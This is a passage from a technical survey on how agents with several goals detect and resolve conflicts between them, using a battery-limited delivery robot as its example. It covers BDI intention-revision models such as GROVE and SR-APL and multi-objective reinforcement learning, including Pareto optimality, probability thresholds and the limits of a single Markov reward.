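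| 70 | the cheapest plans fit but the most expensive do not | depends on the plan |
| 80 | the most expensive plans need only 75 | safe |

The middle answer is the reason for keeping two figures. With 70 units available, a robot that looked only at the worst case would refuse one of the parcels, although three of the four combinations of routes need no more than that. In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents should revise their intentions, Leask calls this kind of unnecessary refusal undercommitment. The robot should accept both parcels and update the summaries as it goes. If it takes the detour for A, the certain total rises to 70, and from then on it must use the main corridor for B.

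The program checks the goals jointly by adding up all their needs at once. It therefore catches the conflict among the three parcels, which each need 20 units from a 50-unit battery and pass every pairwise check. But the joint check can still go wrong in two ways.

The first is that deliveries may share steps. If A's office is on the way to B's, adding A to an existing intention to deliver B might take only 5 more units, so a robot with 50 units could deliver both. A program that adds up separate costs will sometimes wrongly report that such deliveries are impossible. Thangarajah and colleagues' summaries record common subgoals so that an agent can achieve them once for several intentions. Horty and Pollack argued that an agent should judge the cost of a new plan in the context of the plans it already has.

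The second problem arises when there are two resources. Suppose the robot has 70 units of charge and 15 minutes, and B needs 40 units and 8 minutes. The robot can deliver A slowly, using 20 units and 10 minutes, or quickly, using 35 units and 4 minutes. The smallest figures for A are 20 units and 4 minutes, so the certain totals are 60 units and 12 minutes, and the program returns "depends on the plan". But no plan for A uses only 20 units and 4 minutes. The slow plan brings the total time to 18 minutes, and the fast one brings the total charge to 75 units, so the deliveries are incompatible. The program has to compare traces to find this out.

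### Choosing plans that suit the other intentions

When the answer depends on the plan, the agent has to take its other intentions into account as it selects one. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, show what happens if it doesn't. Their agent has a blue, a yellow, a green and a red block on a table. It can stack one block on another but cannot unstack them. It has two goals:

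- a two-block tower with green on top and anything but yellow underneath
- a two-block tower with blue on top and anything but red underneath

An agent written in a typical agent language may choose to put green on blue for the first goal and blue on green for the second. Each plan works alone, but once the agent has put blue on green, the green block is no longer clear and the agent can never build the other tower. Each goal has two plans, which makes four possible pairs, and only the pair that puts green on red and blue on yellow works.

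A programmer could prevent the mistake by adding conditions to the plans, such as "do not use the blue block as a base if you also need it on top". Khan and Lespérance object that programmers would have to foresee every combination of goals. In their language, SR-APL, the agent adopts a plan only if it is consistent with its chosen goals, the plans it has already adopted and its knowledge. SR-APL uses the ranked goals from their earlier work and stores each subgoal as a conjunction with its parent goal, one level below the parent. If the agent drops the parent, it drops the subgoal too, so it doesn't keep gathering blocks for a tower it no longer intends to build.

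The agent's chosen goals are provably consistent with its knowledge, and every action it takes is provably consistent with its intentions as long as nothing else changes the world. However, the consistency check does not expand every subgoal. As Leask points out, it requires only that a new plan leave the existing goals possible, so a conflict may still appear when the agent fills in the details, and the agent then has to repair its plans.

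### Choosing an order for the steps

Some intentions conflict only if the agent carries out their steps in the wrong order. Suppose the robot has to raise its tray to slide parcel A onto a counter, and lower the tray to push parcel B through a hatch. There are six ways to interleave the two plans:

| Order | Result |
| --- | --- |
| raise, slide, lower, push | both parcels delivered |
| lower, push, raise, slide | both parcels delivered |
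| raise, lower, slide, push | the tray is too low for A |
| raise, lower, push, slide | the tray is too low for A |
| lower, raise, push, slide | the tray is too high for B |
| lower, raise, slide, push | the tray is too high for B |

Leask calls the raised tray a preparatory effect because a later action in the same plan depends on it. Thangarajah and colleagues introduced the term, and Leask extended it to actions within one plan. The agent has to protect the effect until the later action is finished. Zatelli and colleagues provide this protection in the agent platform Jason by having the programmer label plans with whatever they might conflict over. The agent then avoids running the conflicting parts of two plans at the same time but runs the rest concurrently, whereas Thangarajah and colleagues schedule whole plans. Reordering helps with the tray but not with the battery, since the two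 deliveries use the same 60 units in any order.

An agent with several intentions has to decide at each moment which one to advance and, if the next step is a subgoal, which plan to use for it. Researchers call this the intention progression problem. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of intentions. Two sequences of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion.

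Yao, Logan, Thangarajah and colleagues therefore built schedulers on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of the possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), a paper on repairing planning problems, describes the four steps that the search repeats. Applied to intentions, they are:

1. Selection: starting from the present situation, follow the steps that look best so far until reaching the edge of the explored tree.
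2. Expansion: add one new step, such as "lower the tray".
3. Simulation: complete the rest of the intentions by some simple rule, such as choosing at random, and score the outcome, for example by the fraction of goals achieved.
4. Backpropagation: use the score to update the averages for all the steps that led there.

A common selection rule, UCT, gives each step the score Q + C√(ln N / n). Q is the step's average reward, N is the number of times the search has visited the situation, n is the number of times it has tried this step there, and C is usually √2. Suppose the search has run 20 times. In 15 runs the robot started with A, for an average reward of 0.8, and in 5 it started with B, for an average of 0.6. The scores are 1.43 for A and 1.69 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average reward. The second term keeps the search from abandoning an option after a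 few unlucky runs.

A scheduler of this kind can take one real step, observe what happened and search again. It needs a model of what each action does, but a programmer doesn't have to label the conflicts, because action sequences that undo an effect needed by a later step earn low scores. A failed search doesn't prove that the goals are incompatible, since it may have missed the few sequences that work.

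### Choosing which goals to pursue

Sometimes no plan or order will achieve everything, and the agent has to leave some goals out. Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf, in *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, propose a fast method called Easy Deliberation, which ignores plans. The developer declares inhibition links and cardinalities. An inhibition link gives one goal precedence over another while the first is active, and a cardinality limits how many goals of one type may be active at once.

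Their example is a cleaning robot that looks for waste by day, patrols at night and recharges when its battery is low. Recharging inhibits everything else. Cleaning up a known piece of waste inhibits looking for more, and only one clean-up goal may be active at a time, starting with the nearest piece. When a goal becomes available, the agent activates it unless an active goal inhibits it or too many goals of its type are already active. The agent then deactivates any goals that the newly activated goal inhibits. When a goal ends, the agent reconsiders the goals that the finished goal was holding back.

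This takes little computation because the agent compares only two goals at a time. In a benchmark where every goal competed with every other, deliberation time grew with the square of the number of goals. Above 100 goals, the agent spent 90% of its time deliberating, but even with 500 goals, deliberation took less than 100 milliseconds. In the cleaning example, processing a single goal took about 100 times as long as in the benchmark, because the program also had to calculate distances and move the robot.

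The method prevents an agent from pursuing two goals at the same time, but the delivery robot can also run out of charge by pursuing them one after the other. Suppose its developer declares that B inhibits A. (Pokahr and colleagues forbid cycles, so A can't also inhibit B.) Once the robot has delivered B, A becomes active, and the robot sets off with 10 units of charge, half of what it needs. Limiting the robot to two active deliveries fails in the same way with three parcels that need 20 units each, because the third delivery becomes active as soon as one of the others is finished.

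The developer can fix both cases with a context condition, which suspends a goal while the condition is false. If the condition for each delivery is that the remaining charge covers it, the robot will not start a delivery it can't finish. But the developer has to work out how much charge each delivery needs, the calculation that summary information automates.

### Repairing intentions when beliefs change

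A set of intentions that passes every check may fail later. But an agent that rechecked everything whenever it learned something would lose the time that intentions are meant to save. Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off by varying how readily agents reconsidered and how fast their world changed. Leask reports that agents that dropped impossible intentions at once usually did better than agents that never reconsidered. The best strategy was to reconsider only after certain kinds of change. Schut and Wooldridge later found that reconsidering is more useful the faster the world changes.

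Often the agent can repair a plan and keep the intention. Suppose the robot started with 70 units, has delivered A by the main corridor and has 50 left. If it finds the corridor to B's office blocked, it can switch to the detour, which brings the whole delivery of B to 45 units. Agent languages differ in how hard they try before giving up:

- In the original AgentSpeak language, an agent abandons an intention if it has no applicable plan for the next step.
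- Sardina and colleagues let the agent give up a blocked subgoal only if a goal further up the tree has another plan. Otherwise it would lose its progress for nothing.
- Unruh and colleagues have the agent adopt a goal of cleaning up after a failure, since an abandoned plan may leave a parcel in the tray and get in the way of other intentions.
- Yao and colleagues make use of the other intentions. If A is waiting for a door to open and a step of B will open it, the agent does that step first.

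If the battery gauge drops to 35 units instead, no plan for B will work and the intention has to go. Grant and colleagues (2010) specified what the agent's beliefs and intentions should look like after such a change. In Leask's summary, they have five postulates:

1. The beliefs are consistent.
2. Every intention is feasible, meaning that the agent believes the preconditions of the intended action are true and that the action will achieve its goal.
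3. The goals of the intentions are logically consistent with one another.
4. The agent does not believe that it has already achieved any of these goals.
5. No other set of intentions that meets the first four postulates has a greater benefit, which is the value of its goals minus the cost of its actions.

If several revised sets are equally beneficial, the agent should choose the one closest to what it intended before.

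These postulates miss the conflict in the original robot's plan to deliver A and B with 50 units of charge. Each delivery is feasible on its own, "A arrives" and "B arrives" do not contradict each other, and neither has happened yet. The fifth postulate makes things worse. If each delivery is worth 100 and each unit of charge costs 1, A alone has a benefit of 80, B alone has 60, and both together have 140, so a robot that intended only one delivery would violate the postulate. Leask traces the problem to Grant and colleagues' assumption that carrying out one intention never affects whether another is feasible. Because the cost function covers sets of actions, a designer could get around this by giving the pair of deliveries a very high cost, but would have to detect the conflict first.

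### GROVE

Leask's own model, GROVE, removes this assumption by considering whole futures. The agent takes the traces from its goal-plan trees, interleaves them in every possible way and discards the interleavings in which one step ruins another. It ranks the remaining ones that it can carry out now, takes the first step of one of the best, updates its beliefs and goals, and starts again. If the ranking is by benefit, Leask proves that the agent satisfies all five of Grant and colleagues' postulates. It also avoids the mistake with A and B, since no interleaving delivers both. (GROVE's conditions are simple true-or-false statements, so a designer would have to encode the charge as a series of levels.)

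The agent intends the goals that it achieves in *all* of its best futures. If delivering only A and delivering only B are equally good, neither goal is achieved in every best future, so the robot intends neither. It begins to intend A only after taking a step towards it, when finishing A becomes easier than starting on B. A GROVE agent can therefore settle a tie only by acting, whereas an agent with intentions in Bratman's sense settles it before acting.

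GROVE handles interruptions well because the agent keeps a history of its actions and looks for a good future that continues from some part of that history, ignoring steps that turned out to be useless. If someone blocks both routes after the robot has collected parcel B and clears them an hour later, a GROVE robot can continue with the parcel in its tray. Leask compares this with an earlier model by Harland and colleagues, in which the agent drops the goal and has to start the plan from the beginning if it adopts the goal again. That agent also checks only the next action of each plan, so it can start on two plans when finishing one makes the other impossible. Leask uses such a case to prove that the earlier model allows behaviour that GROVE rules out.

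### Beliefs that depend on intentions

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* gives each intended action a time and divides beliefs into strong and weak. Strong beliefs do not depend on what the agent intends. Weak beliefs consist of the strong beliefs, the intentions, and everything that follows from them. If the robot intends to deliver A at time 0, it weakly believes that A will have arrived at time 1. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the agent weakly believes it is possible to perform all its intended actions together.

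Let ◇₀ mean "it is possible at time 0 that". The robot with 50 units has these strong beliefs:

◇₀ do(A)₀ ∧ ◇₀ do(B)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(do(A)₀ ∧ do(B)₁)

The agent can deliver A at time 0 or B at time 1, but not both. Intending both is therefore incoherent, and the model rejects this pair, which Grant and colleagues' postulates accept. The model can do so because it has a separate precondition for each *sequence* of actions. The precondition for "A, then B" can be false even if the preconditions for A and for B are both true at the start. But someone has to specify when it is false, since the logic does not derive this from the preconditions of the separate actions.

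As under weak realism, the agent may assume that the preconditions of its intended actions will hold unless it believes otherwise. The robot can plan to deliver B this afternoon without knowing whether the recipient will be in, and can base further plans on that delivery. If it learns that the recipient has gone home, it drops the intention to deliver B and all the plans that depended on it.

A new strong belief can remove an intention, but adopting an intention can never change strong beliefs, such as the robot's belief about its battery.

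Coherence is still a fairly weak requirement, as the paper's household robot example shows. The robot has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not for both. Suppose it intends to buy the food at time 0 and the equipment at time 2. If the only way to do both is to rob a bank at time 1, the intentions are coherent and may imply the robbery. A designer who wants to exclude the robbery has to add a constraint against it.

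The main technical result is a variation on a representation theorem by Katsuno and Mendelzon. Their theorem concerns postulates for revising beliefs, such as that the agent must accept the new information. It shows that a method satisfies the postulates exactly when it amounts to ranking all possible situations by plausibility, with those that fit the old beliefs first, and then keeping the most plausible ones that fit the new information. The 2020 version considers the future only up to a fixed time, so that a single formula can describe the result, and adds a function that selects which intentions to keep. A designer who supplies a suitable ranking and selection function knows that the agent will satisfy the postulates, but still has to work out which ranking is sensible.

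### The cost of checking everything

Adding up the charge for a given set of deliveries is trivial, but finding the best set is much harder because 20 possible deliveries can form over a million sets. According to Leask, Grant and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of intentions has the greatest possible benefit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, though small cases may be easy.

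Plans add to the difficulty. Suppose every goal has two plans, and each plan for the main goal has three subgoals. The tree has 2 × 2³ = 16 traces. If the plans for those subgoals also have three subgoals each, the tree has 2 × 16³ = 8,192 traces. Leask's formula gives only 128 for the larger tree because it adds three subgoals for each layer rather than for each plan. The agent then has to interleave these traces with those for its other goals.

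Leask's bounded version of GROVE samples interleavings at random and accepts one that is good enough. Let p be the chance that a random interleaving is both workable and good enough, l the average length of an interleaving, and b the number of steps the agent has time to simulate. The agent can generate b/l interleavings, so the chance of finding at least one acceptable interleaving is 1 − (1 − p)^(b/l).

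Suppose a third of interleavings work, as with the tray, and the best 5% of those are good enough. Then p is 1/60, and the agent needs 179 samples for a 95% chance of success. If only 1% of interleavings work, it needs 5,990 samples. So sampling becomes less reliable as the intentions conflict more. Leask suggests keeping the best interleaving from the previous cycle, so that a bad sample doesn't make the agent abandon a good plan, and storing a few others as backups.

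### What programmers have to do themselves

Practical languages avoid most of this computation by leaving the checks out. Leask summarizes earlier work in which Bordini and colleagues found that AgentSpeak agents can intend things they believe impossible, so they fail even the check on individual intentions. The language BOID filters goals and plans for conflicts but relies on the programmer to detect and resolve them. Harland and colleagues assume that a separate component decides which goals to activate, but they don't specify how.

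Common data formats don't prevent conflicting intentions either. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for exchanging information about agents' mental states. Its axioms require every intention to fulfil a desire, be supported by a belief and specify a plan. None of the 78 numbered axioms rules out conflicting intentions, so a record of a robot that intends to make both deliveries with 50 units would be valid.

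Zuppiroli and colleagues also tested whether adding the ontology to a prompt helped the language model GPT-4o find contradictions. In two of nine tests, it found some that it had otherwise missed. In one test, which paired tasks with locations, the model rejected checking into a hotel at home with or without the ontology, but rejected buying water filters at work only with it. Buying filters at work is hardly a contradiction, since people can order things from their desks. The axioms do not mention filters or workplaces, so the model must have made that judgement itself. Nine tests are too few to show how well a model detects conflicts between several intentions.

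Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, the full version of a 2020 conference abstract, make it easier to see what an agent will do next. In most agent languages, a rule such as "if the battery is low, go to the dock" is separate from any goal. Bordini and colleagues put such rules inside the plan for the goal they serve. In their example, an agent collects bids for a job and then awards a contract. The award is a step in the plan, whereas in the older style an incoming bid triggers it, so it cannot be predicted from the program. They suggest that this change may help with intention progression, but their experiments measured only speed, finding that the extended version of Jason was faster than the ordinary one on the bidding task.

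Their agent does not check for conflicts. When something happens, it passes the event to every intention with a relevant rule, and each intention responds separately. If the plans for A and B both contain the battery rule, the robot may plan two trips to the dock. At each cycle, three functions written by the programmer choose an event to handle, a plan to adopt and an intention to advance. A programmer could add a joint check to the second function to reject a plan that the battery can't support. A check in the third function would come too late to prevent the conflict, because the agent would already have adopted both intentions.

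## Several objectives in one learned policy

The designer of a learned policy expresses goals as numbers, usually rewards and sometimes thresholds such as "deliver A in at least 90% of rounds". Whether these goals are compatible depends on which combinations of numbers a single policy can achieve.

### Pareto optimality and weighted sums

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent receives one number as its reward at each step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the multi-objective version, in which the reward is a vector, a list with one number for each objective. The value of a policy is also a vector, containing the expected total of each reward. Suppose the robot with 50 units of charge receives (1, 0) when parcel A arrives and (0, 1) when parcel B arrives. Ignoring discounting, the two numbers in its policy's value are the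 probability that A arrives and the probability that B arrives. A policy that always delivers A has the value (1, 0), and one that always delivers B has the value (0, 1).

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal policies. Both delivery policies dominate delivering nothing, which has the value (0, 0). Neither dominates the other, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer either one.

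Designers usually choose a trade-off between objectives with a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization. They give each objective a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and train the policy to maximize the weighted total. This reduces the problem to a single reward, which standard algorithms can handle. However, some Pareto optimal policies do not maximize the total under any weights.

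For example, let A and B each be a load of ten boxes, and let the two objectives be the fractions of each load that arrive. The robot can take all ten boxes to one office. It can also visit both offices, but this uses extra charge, so it delivers only four boxes to each. Let w be the weight on A:

| Plan | Outcome | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All boxes to A's office | (1, 0) | w |
| All boxes to B's office | (0, 1) | 1 − w |
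| Four boxes to each | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |

None of these plans dominates another. But w and 1 − w add up to 1, so the larger of them is at least 0.5, and the compromise never has the highest total. If the robot could deliver six boxes to each office, the compromise would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces this limitation to outcomes in concave regions of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

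The robot could also flip a coin each morning to decide which office gets all its boxes. This gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. According to the *Practical Guide*, random mixtures of policies that are each best for some set of weights can match or beat every other policy's averages. But on any given run, the coin flip leaves one office with no boxes. If both offices need paper today, the dispatcher should prefer the (0.4, 0.4) compromise.

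### Scoring averages and averaging scores

Suppose the dispatcher scores an outcome by the fraction that reaches the worse-served office. There are two ways to apply this score to a policy:

| Plan | Average outcome | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All boxes to A's office | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four boxes to each | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

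*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls these criteria scalarised expected returns (the score of the average) and expected scalarised returns (the average of the scores). They always agree when the score is a weighted sum. With other scores they can differ, and the choice depends on how people will use the policy. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for a late day with an early one, so the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should score each journey separately and then average the scores. The same applies to a patient who will have a treatment only once.

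Averaging the scores makes training harder. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the value of whatever follows. This lets the agent ignore the rewards it has already received. But a robot trying to serve the worse-off office needs a policy that includes a record of its past deliveries, because if it has already taken four boxes to A, it should take the next one to B.

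### Testing whether thresholds are feasible

A designer who does not want to choose weights can set a minimum for each objective. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm that takes a model of the environment, a list of properties that a run may have, and a minimum probability for each property. The algorithm determines whether any policy meets all the minimums and, if so, produces one.

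A threshold is individually feasible if some policy meets it under the model, and several thresholds are jointly feasible if a single policy meets them all. Joint feasibility is the counterpart of joint consistency for a learned policy. The thresholds correspond to the agent's intentions and the model to its beliefs, and the model can be just as mistaken as beliefs can.

Etessami and colleagues give an example with one decision and three actions. The first action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. The agent can meet a threshold of 0.6 for target 1 or 0.8 for target 2, but not both. It can meet thresholds of 0.55 and 0.25 together by choosing between the first and third actions with equal probability.

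When each objective is to reach one of a set of final states, the test is a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the expected number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. They must be zero or more, and they must meet three conditions:

1. For each state that is not final, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals equals the probability of starting there.
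2. For each final state, the expected number of arrivals equals the probability that the run ends there.
3. For each objective, the probabilities of the final states that achieve it add up to at least its threshold.

A solution to the program also gives the policy. If the solution has the agent take one action three times on average in a certain state and another action once, the policy should choose them there with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Etessami and colleagues prove that when the program has no solution, no policy meets the thresholds, not even one that uses the agent's whole history.

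The robot with parcels A and B makes only one decision, so its program is very small. Let a, b and n be the probabilities that it delivers A, delivers B and delivers nothing. Then a + b + n = 1. If each parcel must arrive with probability at least p, then a ≥ p and b ≥ p, so 2p ≤ 1. The robot can therefore meet both thresholds for any p up to 0.5, even though it never delivers both parcels in the same round. At p = 0.5, it flips a fair coin to choose which parcel to deliver.

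Joint feasibility therefore does not imply joint consistency, because different runs may achieve different objectives. If n events have probabilities of at least p₁, …, pₙ, the probability that they all happen together is at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). With two thresholds of 0.5, this bound is zero. With two thresholds of 0.6, any policy that met both thresholds would have to deliver both parcels in at least 20% of rounds, which the battery makes impossible.

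If the robot has three parcels of 20 units each and can deliver any two of them, the thresholds are feasible up to p = 2/3. For n goals of which any n − 1 can be achieved together, the limit is (n − 1)/n, the same fraction as in Goldstein's theory of partial intentions.

A designer who wants both parcels to arrive in the same round has to add "A and B both arrive" as a separate objective. With 50 units of charge, that objective is infeasible at any threshold above zero. Requiring both arrivals together is equivalent to requiring each one separately only when every threshold is 1, since events that are each certain are also certain together.

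Some combinations of goals require the policy to remember a decision. In another of Etessami and colleagues' examples, the agent can either keep returning to one place forever or leave it for good and keep visiting another, and each outcome should have some chance of happening. If the agent flips a coin every time it could leave, it is certain to leave eventually. To give both outcomes a chance, it has to flip the coin once and stick to the result, which is much like forming an intention.

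For fixed properties, the test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Computing the whole Pareto front exactly can take much longer, because even two objectives can produce a front with very many corners. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the front efficiently.

### What one reward function can express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed, is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what this assumes. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and they look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. Such a reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

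- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing X and Y with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
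- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. The last axiom makes it possible to split the utility of a history into rewards for its steps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can no longer express incomparable or incommensurable goals.

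Thresholds can violate both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small abstract problem, but the robot example also works. Suppose the dispatcher wants A to arrive as often as possible, provided that B arrives in at least half of the rounds. A coin flip, (0.5, 0.5), meets this condition and always delivering A, (1, 0), does not, so the coin flip is better. Mixing each policy half and half with always delivering B turns the coin flip into (0.25, 0.75) and "always A" into (0.5, 0.5). Both mixtures meet the condition, but the second delivers A more often, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

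The dispatcher ranks the coin flip above "always B" and "always B" above "always A". Adding any amount of "always A" to the coin flip makes B arrive in fewer than half of the rounds, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "always B", which violates continuity.

Rewarding the robot for each delivery does not reliably train it to meet the dispatcher's condition. If both parcels earn the same reward, the coin flip is optimal, but so is always delivering A, which breaks the condition. If one parcel earns more, the optimal policy is always to deliver that one. Methods that impose constraints during training avoid this problem by treating the threshold separately from the main reward.

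*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies limits that do not involve thresholds. It defines one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies and shows that, for some of these tasks, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

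A version for the robot is to visit one office in the morning and the other in the afternoon, in either order. Suppose the policy sees only the time of day. Write AB for visiting A's office and then B's, and so on:

1. The total reward for AB is the morning reward for A plus the afternoon reward for B. For BA it is the morning reward for B plus the afternoon reward for A.
2. The totals for AA and BB use the same four rewards, so AA + BB = AB + BA.
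3. If AB and BA both have the highest possible total, AA and BB must have it too.

The reward therefore cannot make both acceptable schedules optimal without also making it optimal to visit the same office twice. Adding the morning's visit to the state solves this by letting the afternoon reward depend on it.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The algorithm requires a known environment. Even if a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

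*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers three kinds of task, including those with several objectives, and derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express the designer's ranking of policies.

### Objectives with different time preferences

The main argument for weighted sums is a theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each objective, and the combined preference, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that two options are equally good overall whenever they are equally good on every objective. It follows that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Anyone who rejects weighted sums must therefore reject one of these assumptions, and there may be good reason to. If two objectives each favor a different recipient and have equal weights, always serving the same recipient scores exactly as well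 as flipping a coin between the two, even though the coin flip seems fairer.

Even for those who accept the assumptions, a weighted sum fails when the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play every day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two values gives:

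| Plan | Value on the first day |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves a general version of this problem. If objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov combination of the objectives can both satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and keep the agent's preferences about tomorrow the same when tomorrow comes.

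The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned. It stores only one extra number for each objective, and these numbers partly serve as an intention because they keep the agent to its earlier plan.

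They can also hold it for too long, since the first day's preferences determine everything later. Pitis suggests letting the weights return gradually to the agent's current preferences. This is a numerical version of the question of when an agent should reconsider its intentions.

### Whether a single reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They say a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted combinations miss some good policies and that no single number can represent a strict ranking of objectives, in which the less important ones only break ties.

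The objection about rankings is strongest when outcomes are uncertain. If a robot has three goals and knows which ones each plan will achieve, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict ranking like Khan and Lespérance's, because each goal is worth more than all the goals below it combined. When outcomes are uncertain, a robot using the same weights could give up a 1% chance of its top goal, worth 0.04, to make sure of its second goal, worth up to 2, which a strict ranking forbids.

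Designers still use weighted sums of this kind. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information to answer questions. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving evidence, with both scores ranging from 0 to 1. With this weight, a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can earn more than a better one. For example, an answer scoring 0.6 with full progress earns 0.85, while an answer scoring 0.8 with no progress earns only 0.8. But the progress score also lets the agent learn from a question when all its attempts have equally good answers.

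Part of this dispute comes from treating a single reward and a weighted sum as the same thing. In the example with the boxes, the designer could reward the robot at the end of each round according to the fraction delivered to the worse-served office. Maximizing this single reward selects the compromise, which no weighted sum selects. Any score for a whole run can work this way if the state includes enough of the run's history. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms alone guarantee a reward, provided it can depend on the whole history. No such reward can express a score for the average outcome that ranks the coin flip above both of the policies it mixes, because the expected reward of a mixture is never higher than that of its best component.

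A single reward is therefore enough for many goals that concern one run, but not for thresholds on how often things happen. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument for vector rewards when the goals may change. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately, while one that has seen only the total has to learn again. The *Practical Guide* describes a city that trains a traffic controller with pollution as one objective, then finds high levels around a school. The city now needs to split that objective in two, which is easier if it recorded the measurements separately.

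Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. This argument seems weaker, because they describe evolution as optimizing only for reproduction. If so, a process with one objective produced agents with several, which is close to what Silver and colleagues had in mind.

### Sub-agents that each expect to be in control

Another way to handle several objectives is to use a separate learner for each. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each sub-agent has its own reward function and learns Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow from taking an action now. A central arbitrator adds the sub-agents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

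The result depends on what each sub-agent assumes about later actions. In ordinary Q-learning, a learner assumes that it will choose the best action for its own reward from the next step on. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two goals in which this assumption leads the agent to do nothing. Applied to the robot, each delivery is worth 1, making one delivery ends the round, waiting uses no charge, and the discount factor is 0.9:

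| Action now | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The sub-agent for A values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the robot will deliver A on the next step, while the sub-agent for B assumes the robot will deliver B. Either estimate could be right, but not both, since the robot can make only one delivery. The arbitrator still adds the two estimates and chooses to wait. The robot then faces the same choice on the next step, so it waits forever.

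Adding up the best values for each objective repeats the mistake of checking intentions one at a time. The total is at least as large as the best value achievable for the objectives together, and it is larger when the sub-agents disagree about what to do next. This overestimate can trap the agent in a state that Laroche and colleagues call an attractor. With two equal rewards, an attractor appears whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting has the highest sum. Removing the option to wait does not always help either, since the agent can keep moving among similar states without achieving a goal.

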